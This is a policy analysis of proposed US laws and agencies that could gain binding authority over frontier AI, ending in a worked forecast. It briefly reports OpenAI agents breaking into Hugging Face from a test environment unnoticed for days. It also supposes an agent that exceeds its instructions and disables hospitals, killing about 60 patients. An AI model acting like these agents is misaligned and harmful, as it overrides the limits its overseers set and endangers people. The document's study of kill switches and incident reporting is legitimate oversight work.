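Obernolte, a California Republican, also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which they released on June 4. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), safety groups liked its focus on catastrophic risk but attacked its plan to override state laws.

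### Bills and drafts that followed it

The two House bills of July 23 appeared within 48 hours of OpenAI's announcement because their sponsors had started work earlier. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before the announcement. The FRONTIER Act developed from the June draft over seven weeks of revision. This sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

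#### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

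Supporters say the kill switch would help the industry as well as protect the public. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", one says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The campaign group ControlAI backed the bill but said preventing human extinction would take more.

A shutdown order also works only if someone knows that a model is misbehaving. Easterly writes that OpenAI took several days to realize its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had contained the break-in on its own.

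#### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925 would give the main power to the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to let a licensed auditor see their unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

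The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how an emergency order would work:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
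2. A longer order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
3. The company can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The July break-in would probably have counted as a "critical safety incident" under the bill, since the term includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even without harm. OpenAI would then have had to report it. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have had to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more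 than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add requirements for containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the July incident, and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

If the FRONTIER Act became law, forecasters could disagree about how to classify it. The commerce secretary would have the power to stop a model, which suggests classifying it as an existing agency given new powers. But in November Trahan added an Office of AI Security within the department to the proposal. If Congress gave that office its own power to issue orders, it would count as a new executive agency, as the TSA did. The forecasting question should specify which official's orders count before anyone assigns probabilities.

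The two House bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's emergency orders. The homeland security secretary could not then use the kill switch bill's shutdown power on those grounds, unless Congress changed one of the bills.

#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's version

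In September three senators were negotiating another bill. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators had published no text and had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had canceled an earlier committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety.

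On October 16, Politico published a draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress as its own proposal. The Next Web reported that under this draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the order afterward. Anthropic's draft protects better against a mistaken or vindictive order, but a dangerous model could keep running while the judge decided. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because it would not require outside evaluators to have a license.

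| Proposal | First public | Who would hold authority | Could they stop a model? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer refuses evaluation | Introduced |
| CAISI bill | Before the incident | CAISI, without binding power | No | Approved by House Science |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23, 2026 | Homeland security secretary | Yes | Introduced |
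| FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | Commerce secretary and a new under secretary | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Referred to two House committees |
| Senate draft | September 2026 | Not settled | Yes, before release | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | The government, with a court's approval | Yes, after proving its case | Leaked |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Every authority they name is a department or office that answers to the president, not an independent regulator. This fits both the base rates and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The proposals name different departments, however, so a forecaster can be more confident about the kind of body than about which one it will be.

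### The fight over state laws

The biggest threat to a federal law is the dispute over whether it should override the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a Cruz provision that would have restricted state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The June draft revived a milder version, which would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

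Supporters of a national standard argue that companies should not have to follow differing state rules. Obernolte argued for the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that clear national rules would protect the public and keep the United States ahead in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office argued that the federal government could run the states' transparency and auditing requirements better, and that state attorneys general could still help enforce them.

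Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June plan a "generational mistake" because states have acted while Congress has stalled. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would override state laws so broadly that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

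The sponsors responded by narrowing the override. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on the subjects it covers, such as audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Several safety groups then endorsed the bill. One endorsement, published by Capitol Releases, still asked Congress not to cancel state laws until federal replacements were ready. This concern is serious because the public could lose state protections for months if the override took effect at once. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials 180 days to write the first rules and existing large developers a year to publish their safety plans.

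### The position in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure doesn't measure support for a frontier AI regulator, since some voters may have been thinking of data centers' effect on their electricity bills. Legislation that Congress has not passed will lapse in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

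AI has become part of a contest for the Senate leadership. In a November 19 letter, Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for an AI plan they could begin on their first day (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted rules to hold companies accountable and independent evaluation of models, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Days earlier, he had said that the government should regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). The airplane comparison suggests approval before use, but his letter did not name an agency that would grant it.

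Hickenlooper also proposed a Senate select committee on AI, as Senators Ben Ray Luján and Ruben Gallego had in September. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for the harm their products cause. In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a select committee to Democratic leaders.

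The case for such a committee is that AI develops quickly and falls under many existing committees. But chairmen seldom give up jurisdiction, as the 9/11 Commission found. Hickenlooper avoided a fight with them by saying the new committee would complement theirs, but that would also give it less control over which bills pass. Hickok and Rotenberg care more about openness than about which committee does the work, and they criticize Schumer for holding much of the Senate's work on AI in 2023 behind closed doors. A congressional committee can investigate companies and draft laws, but it cannot regulate AI developers itself.

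Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, or 67 senators if all 100 voted. A new president will take office in January 2029, six months before the third anniversary of the incident.

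## Which United States agencies could take on frontier AI

The bills before Congress name several departments, and none has become law. If a serious incident happened tomorrow, officials would have to rely on what their agencies already have. How much an agency could do would depend on whether it had legal power it could use immediately, technical staff with secure facilities, existing access to the developers, and political backing.

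In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) offers a standard for the first of these. The paper draws on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and proposes that developers report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and the company's records to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness. The proposal applies only to models that companies have released to the public, so it might not have covered the July break-in, which began in a test environment.

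### Commerce: the testers and the export controllers

The Commerce Department has the government's main office for testing AI models, and it has already used one of its powers to restrict a model. The testing office is weak, and that power belongs to a different part of the department.

That office is CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. The House bill to write it into law would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the office still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

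The White House has also been taking over the management of CAISI, so the center's place in the Commerce Department doesn't reliably show who directs its work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that about six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help run the center. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

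The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has the binding power that CAISI lacks. In June, it made Anthropic seek licenses for two models just by sending a letter. Companies also have limited grounds to fight such decisions, because the export control statute exempts these decisions from the law that businesses ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court. But BIS controls exports and foreigners' access, and its staff specialize in licensing and enforcement. To judge whether a model was dangerous, it would probably depend on CAISI, the intelligence agencies or the developer.

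### The nuclear laboratories, the NSA and the Pentagon

The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have scientists with security clearances, classified supercomputers and decades of experience handling dangerous information, all of which CAISI lacks. The department also has one relevant legal power. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment they are created, even if a private company creates them. The department could use that law against a developer whose model revealed such designs, but not against one whose model helped hackers or designed a pathogen.

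The laboratories' access to developers depends on politics. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees them, had worked with Anthropic since 2024 to check whether its Claude models could reveal nuclear secrets. In February 2026, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The nuclear agency then paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The president's dispute with Anthropic was over military contracts, not nuclear safety.

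The NSA has codebreakers, hackers and secure buildings, and it already helps write guidance on AI incidents. It can set security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems, but it has no general power over what a private developer trains or releases. The court cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April 2026. At the time, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was still defending its decision to label Anthropic a security risk.

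The Defense Department's leverage comes mostly from buying AI. It can set the terms of its contracts and, in some circumstances, exclude a company from its supply chain. Its research chief, Emil Michael, is also designing the process for reporting AI incidents.

### CISA, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission

CISA, the cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security, can order civilian federal agencies to fix their computer systems, but it cannot order AI developers to do so. After a cyberattack by a model, CISA could warn other likely targets and help victims who asked, which would make it prominent without giving it control of the model. CISA had roughly 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a third of them that year.

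White House staff have the president's attention and can call a developer's chief executive. The National Security Council coordinates departments, and the National Cyber Director advises on cyber policy, but neither can punish a company. White House staff's influence also depends heavily on who holds the jobs. Susie Wiles, then the president's chief of staff, directed the agencies' AI work for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has since become the lead official on AI.

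Outsiders have trouble seeing what this group decides. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has powers it could use on AI developers, although it is not a safety agency. It can require companies to answer detailed questions, as it did in 2024 with several AI developers and their investors. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and some of its past settlements required companies to delete algorithms built from improperly obtained data. If a developer lied about its safety precautions, the FTC could open a case immediately. But the law against unfair or deceptive practices is general and would not make the FTC the regulator of frontier AI. The administration's 2025 AI plan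 also told the FTC to review earlier investigations that might burden AI innovation.

| Candidate | Legal power it could use tomorrow | Staff and secure facilities | Access to developers | Political backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None over developers | Small expert staff | Voluntary testing agreements | Support from both parties in Congress |
| BIS | Export licensing | Licensing and enforcement staff | Through license applications | The administration has already used it |
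| Energy Department | Control of nuclear secrets | Strong | Research partnerships | One Senate bill |
| NSA | None over private models | Strong | As a user and adviser | A growing role in White House plans |
| Defense Department | Contract terms and exclusion | Strong | As a major customer | Chosen to design incident reporting |
| CISA | None over developers | Cyber specialists, after deep cuts | Mostly voluntary | One House bill |
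| White House staff | None of their own | Small, with borrowed experts | Direct contact with executives | The president |
| FTC | Demands for information and lawsuits | Mostly lawyers and economists | By legal demand | Little |

The candidate agencies have very unequal budgets. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave BIS $191 million, the FTC about $426 million, CISA about $2.9 billion and the National Nuclear Security Administration about $24 billion. Most of that money had nothing to do with AI, and the figures predate the Trump administration's cuts. But even BIS, with the smallest of the four budgets, had about 19 times what CAISI could receive in 2026. The NSA's budget and headcount are secret.

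An agency with a big budget may still lack useful evidence about a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. CAISI's tests are an exception, but they also require the companies' consent.

### Emergency powers that need no new law

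A president who wanted to act before Congress did would probably first consider two older statutes, neither of which clearly authorizes the government to stop a dangerous model.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other work. After an incident, officials could use it to obtain computing power or the help of a developer's engineers. It is poorly suited to shutting down an AI service, because it works by ordering companies to supply things. It is also unclear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

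The Defense Production Act's power to gather information would be more useful. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one in a day. Someone who willfully refused to comply could face a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The prison term is the stronger deterrent, because the fine is trivial for these companies. Congress has to keep renewing most of the act's powers, so a forecaster would need to check that they are still in force.

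The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The act would fit a stolen model or a foreign customer using a model to plan attacks, but it would fit poorly if an American model caused harm at home without foreign involvement. The act also protects the exchange of information. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that protection to block restrictions on the video app TikTok, and an AI developer could make a similar argument about its model.

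Neither act would make an agency the lasting regulator of frontier AI. A reporting order would give officials information but no power to decide whether a company may train or release a model, and an emergency order would last only as long as the president and the courts allowed. Procurement rules would not create a lasting regulator either, but the government has tested them much further.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

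In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The department had already cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated how AI would change mass surveillance.

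On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

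Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, a week after the ultimatum. It rested on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

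| | California district court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on sensitive national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
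| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, September 25 |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the 2010 law was aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would do so. The law also did not let Hegseth bar contractors from unrelated business with the company. The government's lawyers had already retreated from his announcement, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work and to write software for a military system under a general license, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

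The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that limits Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority considered the company's motive irrelevant. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading could turn an openly negotiated contract term into a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson argued similarly in dissent that Congress meant the law for hostile acts carried out by deception.

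The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin gave great weight to undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. She noted that the best-known refusals involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix them. The D.C. Circuit worried more about the future, because a dispute during an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

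That worry is reasonable even if the designation was not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. The department could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do. Its continued negotiations with Anthropic also weaken the claim that it feared sabotage. Michael wrote the memo calling the company an unacceptable threat on March 2. On March 4, the day after the designation, he wrote to the company that "we are very close here".

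On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

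The case shows how quickly the government can hurt a developer with a power it already has. Lin had blocked the broadest measures by late March. Anthropic estimated that if the blocked measures came back, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in total revenue for 2026. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, describing the company's possible losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

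The designation still doesn't give the department binding authority over frontier AI. The department could refuse to buy Claude and bar contractors from supplying it, but could not decide what Anthropic trained or released to everyone else. A developer with no government business would have little to lose. The department was also using its power to try to loosen Anthropic's limits on Claude, whereas a safety regulator would more often want to tighten a developer's limits.

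### Who would act first, and who would last

In the first weeks after an incident, the White House would probably run the response. It can reach the companies and every agency, and it already directs much of CAISI's work. CAISI, the NSA and the nuclear laboratories would supply the experts, depending on whether the danger was a cyberattack, a weapon or a model acting without instructions. If a company refused to cooperate, BIS is the agency most likely to issue a binding order, as it has already done once.

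The first body to act often loses control later, as Tom Ridge's White House office did after 9/11. A lasting regulator needs legal power over companies, which White House staff lack. It also needs money from Congress, rules that companies can read in advance, and a way for companies to appeal its decisions.

On those grounds, the Commerce Department is the strongest candidate for lasting authority. It has staff who test AI systems and the power to control exports, and the most detailed House bill would build on both. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that building the institutions needed to govern advanced AI will take years, which is another reason to start with an existing department.

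The case for Commerce has two weak points. The department exists largely to promote American business, and combining promotion with safety caused trouble at both the Atomic Energy Commission and the old offshore drilling agency. If CAISI keeps losing leaders and staff, Congress may also decide there is too little left to build on. The Energy Department would then look like a stronger candidate, because its laboratories already have the people and buildings. CISA would have its best chance after a cyberattack on hospitals or power companies, when members of Congress might care more about protecting the victims than about controlling the model.

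### Civilian or security control

People who want a security agency in charge can argue that the worst risks, such as a model that can break into power companies or help design a weapon, involve secrets that a civilian office may not be allowed to see. Foreign spies may also try to steal such a model. The NSA and the Defense Department have cleared staff and can work around the clock, while CAISI would have to hire people first. Judges also tend to defer to the military on security, as the D.C. Circuit did, so the military's orders might survive lawsuits that would delay a civilian regulator.

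That deference is also a reason for caution, because it removes a check on officials who act out of anger or favoritism. Security agencies work in secret, and the public learned of the NSA's expanded surveillance only years after 9/11. They are also customers of AI developers, and a department that wants models for war has a reason to overlook risks in a model it likes and to punish a developer whose limits it dislikes. For example, Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is now designing how Anthropic and its rivals must report their mistakes.

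A civilian regulator could publish its findings, hear from outside experts and treat the military as one user among many. But those advantages depend on how the administration runs it. If the regulator stops publishing and takes direction from the White House, it loses much of what is supposed to distinguish it from a security agency.

A civilian agency can regulate a dangerous technology. The regulators that Ortega uses as models, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, are civilian bodies, although the accidents they guard against could kill thousands of people. Civilian and security agencies can also share the work, as they do for dangerous pathogens. The health and agriculture departments decide which laboratories may hold the pathogens, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. For frontier AI, a civilian agency could issue orders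 and hear appeals, while the NSA and the nuclear laboratories tested for dangers that require secret knowledge to assess. The law would have to guarantee the civilian agency access to the test results so that it could examine the evidence behind its decisions.

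## A worked forecast and the signs that it is wrong

The Commerce Department looks like the strongest candidate for lasting authority over frontier AI. The worked example below estimates how likely that is. Its probabilities are illustrative judgments, not published estimates, and readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate.

### The incident

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, the public learns that a frontier model has disabled a hospital chain's computers and that about 60 patients have died. The model was working as an agent for a business customer and went far beyond its instructions. Its developer confirms this the same day. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. The three forecast dates are then May 30, 2027, March 1, 2028, and March 1, 2030.

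An event like this is plausible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected these to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050 and, if one occurred, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 16 percent chance of one by 2031. Everything below assumes the incident has happened.

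The new Democratic majorities in Congress will be able to block the president's nominees, which could leave a new agency without a head (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). President Trump will still be able to veto any federal AI law (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

### From the base rates to a three-year forecast

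The forecast starts with the three-year date because every change in the record of 15 disasters took effect within 34 months. The table begins with the base rates, calculated with one imaginary case added to each outcome, and then shifts percentage points between outcomes.

| Step | New independent regulator | New executive agency | Empowered existing agency | Industry safety body | No lasting change |
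|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 15 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| People forget disasters that changed nothing | −1 | −2 | −5 | 0 | +8 |
| The Supreme Court ended most removal protection | −12 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agency licenses frontier AI | 0 | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers have most of the expertise | 0 | −8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| AI advances quickly | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivalry with China, and a president who opposes regulation | 0 | −3 | −5 | 0 | +8 |
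| Bills are ready, and developers want rules | 0 | +6 | +8 | −1 | −13 |
| Result | 2 | 28 | 48 | 4 | 18 |

The Supreme Court's ruling justifies a large adjustment to the forecast because it is settled law. The adjustment for AI's speed is small because the effect of that speed is mostly a guess. There is no adjustment for disputed harm because the developer in this example has admitted what happened. The government's own demand for AI matters later, in the choice between civilian and security agencies.

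The last adjustment has the largest effect on the forecast of whether anything changes, and it rests on very recent events. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve.

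An agency can gain money or duties without gaining binding authority, so not all of the 48 points for existing agencies count. In five of the eight cases where a disaster empowered an existing agency, the agency gained or tightened control over the dangerous activity itself. In the other three, FEMA after Katrina, the EPA after Bhopal and CISA after the two cyberattacks mainly gained duties or the power to demand reports. Five-eighths of 48 is 30, and adding 28 points for a new executive agency and 2 for an independent regulator gives a 60 percent chance that some federal body holds binding authority after three years.

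### Dividing the 60 percent

Commerce gets 30 of the 60 points. All three bills favor it, but bills can change a lot before they pass, as the plan for a standalone consumer finance agency did in 2010. Homeland Security and Energy share 10 points, partly because an attack on hospitals would strengthen the case for CISA. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies share another 10, and a new agency outside the existing departments gets the last 10.

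The forecasts for the earlier dates depend on how much of this would already have happened. Of the 13 past changes, one (8 percent) took effect within about three months and two (15 percent) within a year. The example uses higher shares, 10 and 30 percent, because Congress already has detailed bills and SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately.

| Who holds binding authority | Existing body, three years | New body, three years | Total, three years | One year (× 0.3) | 90 days (× 0.1) |
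|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 16 | 14 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Homeland Security or Energy | 8 | 2 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Defense or an intelligence agency | 6 | 4 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| New agency outside the departments | 0 | 10 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| No federal body | — | — | 40% | 82% | 94% |

Using the same multiplier for every body probably overstates the chances of a standalone agency at the early dates, since it would take longest to set up. The split between existing and new bodies is also uncertain, because it depends on whether a law gives the power to the commerce secretary or to a new office within the department, but Commerce's total would be the same either way.

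The low figure at 90 days agrees with *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), which concluded that a full licensing system would probably need substantial new legislation that could be months or years away.

A year without a law should lower the three-year forecast only a little. The forecast assigns 18 of its 60 percentage points to the period up to March 2028. If no law has passed by then, removing those 18 points leaves 42 out of 82, or 51 percent.

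### Changing the assumptions

Suppose first that when the hospitals failed, the House had already passed a bill and 60 senators supported it. That justifies moving 10 more points out of "no lasting change", 8 to existing agencies and 2 to new executive ones. Existing agencies then have 56 points. Because the bill contains the power to block models, seven-eighths of those points count instead of five-eighths, which makes 49. Adding 30 points for new executive agencies and 2 for an independent regulator brings the total to 81 percent. The timing changes more than the total. If 30 percent of the eventual change came within 90 days and 70 percent within a year, the chance would be 24 percent at 90 days and 57 percent at one year.

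If Trump instead vetoes every bill and Congress cannot override him, no statute could become law until the next president takes office in January 2029, just over 13 months before the last forecast date. Only three of the 13 past changes took effect that quickly. Congress would have had two years to prepare, but the new president might also refuse to sign. Halving the total to 30 percent seems reasonable. The small chances at the earlier dates allow for courts accepting a broad reading of an older law.

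| Assumptions | 90 days | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 6% | 18% | 60% |
| A bill is close to passage | 24% | 57% | 81% |
| Trump vetoes every bill | 1% | 3% | 30% |
| Past independent regulators recoded as existing agencies | 6% | 17% | 56% |

The last row shows the effect of the dispute over how to code Enron and the 2008 crisis. The choice of coding changed the base rates considerably but barely changes this forecast, because the adjustment for the Supreme Court's ruling had already moved most of the affected points to executive agencies.

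Whether Trump would sign a bill matters far more to the forecast than the details of the historical record. If a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that he would veto everything, and a 30 percent chance of binding authority in that case, the central forecast of 60 percent implies an 80 percent chance if he would sign something (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60). Time is therefore better spent learning what he would accept than refining that record.

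### What forecasting platforms expected

None of the published questions below is about who would regulate frontier AI after a disaster. Their forecasts give the chance of a related policy whether or not a disaster occurs. The central forecast assumes a disaster, so its probability should generally be higher for the same policy and date.

Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, a question on a site where people bet play money, stood at 44 percent in April 2026 for a license by 2028. The central forecast gives only 18 percent for binding authority of any kind by March 2028, even after 60 deaths. Part of the gap may come from the question's wording, which accepts any American "policy" that requires a license, not only a statute. The market also had few traders. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed 16 percent for a regulator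 modeled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027. Together, the two estimates suggest that traders expected an existing agency to issue any licenses.

Forecasts on earlier questions are a reason not to raise the one-year figure too far. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) fell from 10 percent in October 2024 to 0.1 percent a year later, as the question's deadline approached. In December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was that a federal law regulating AI systems had a 1 percent chance of being enacted before 2026. But those questions closed before the July 2026 break-in and the midterm elections, so they are weak evidence of what Congress would do after both events.

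The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, and 50 percent by 2030, that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. This condition is easier to meet because any of the three governments would do, but harder because it requires an actual restriction, and an agency could hold the power to block a release for years without using it. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic did not count because the company had already released the models.

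### Security agencies, a national project or a civilian regulator

Some writers expect the government to run AI development rather than regulate it. The best-documented estimate comes from *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a May 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants considered the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone builds it in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. They gave a 46 percent chance that, if this happened, the military or an intelligence agency would control the project.

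Multiplying those figures gives about 16 percent for a project under security control. This is close to the 10 percent for security agencies in the worked example, but the two figures measure different things. The workshop counted a project as government-led only if officials both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. A White House that could halt a company's training for safety reasons, but never did and left the model with the company, would not qualify. Under the standard used here, a legal power to halt training would be binding authority even if it were never used.

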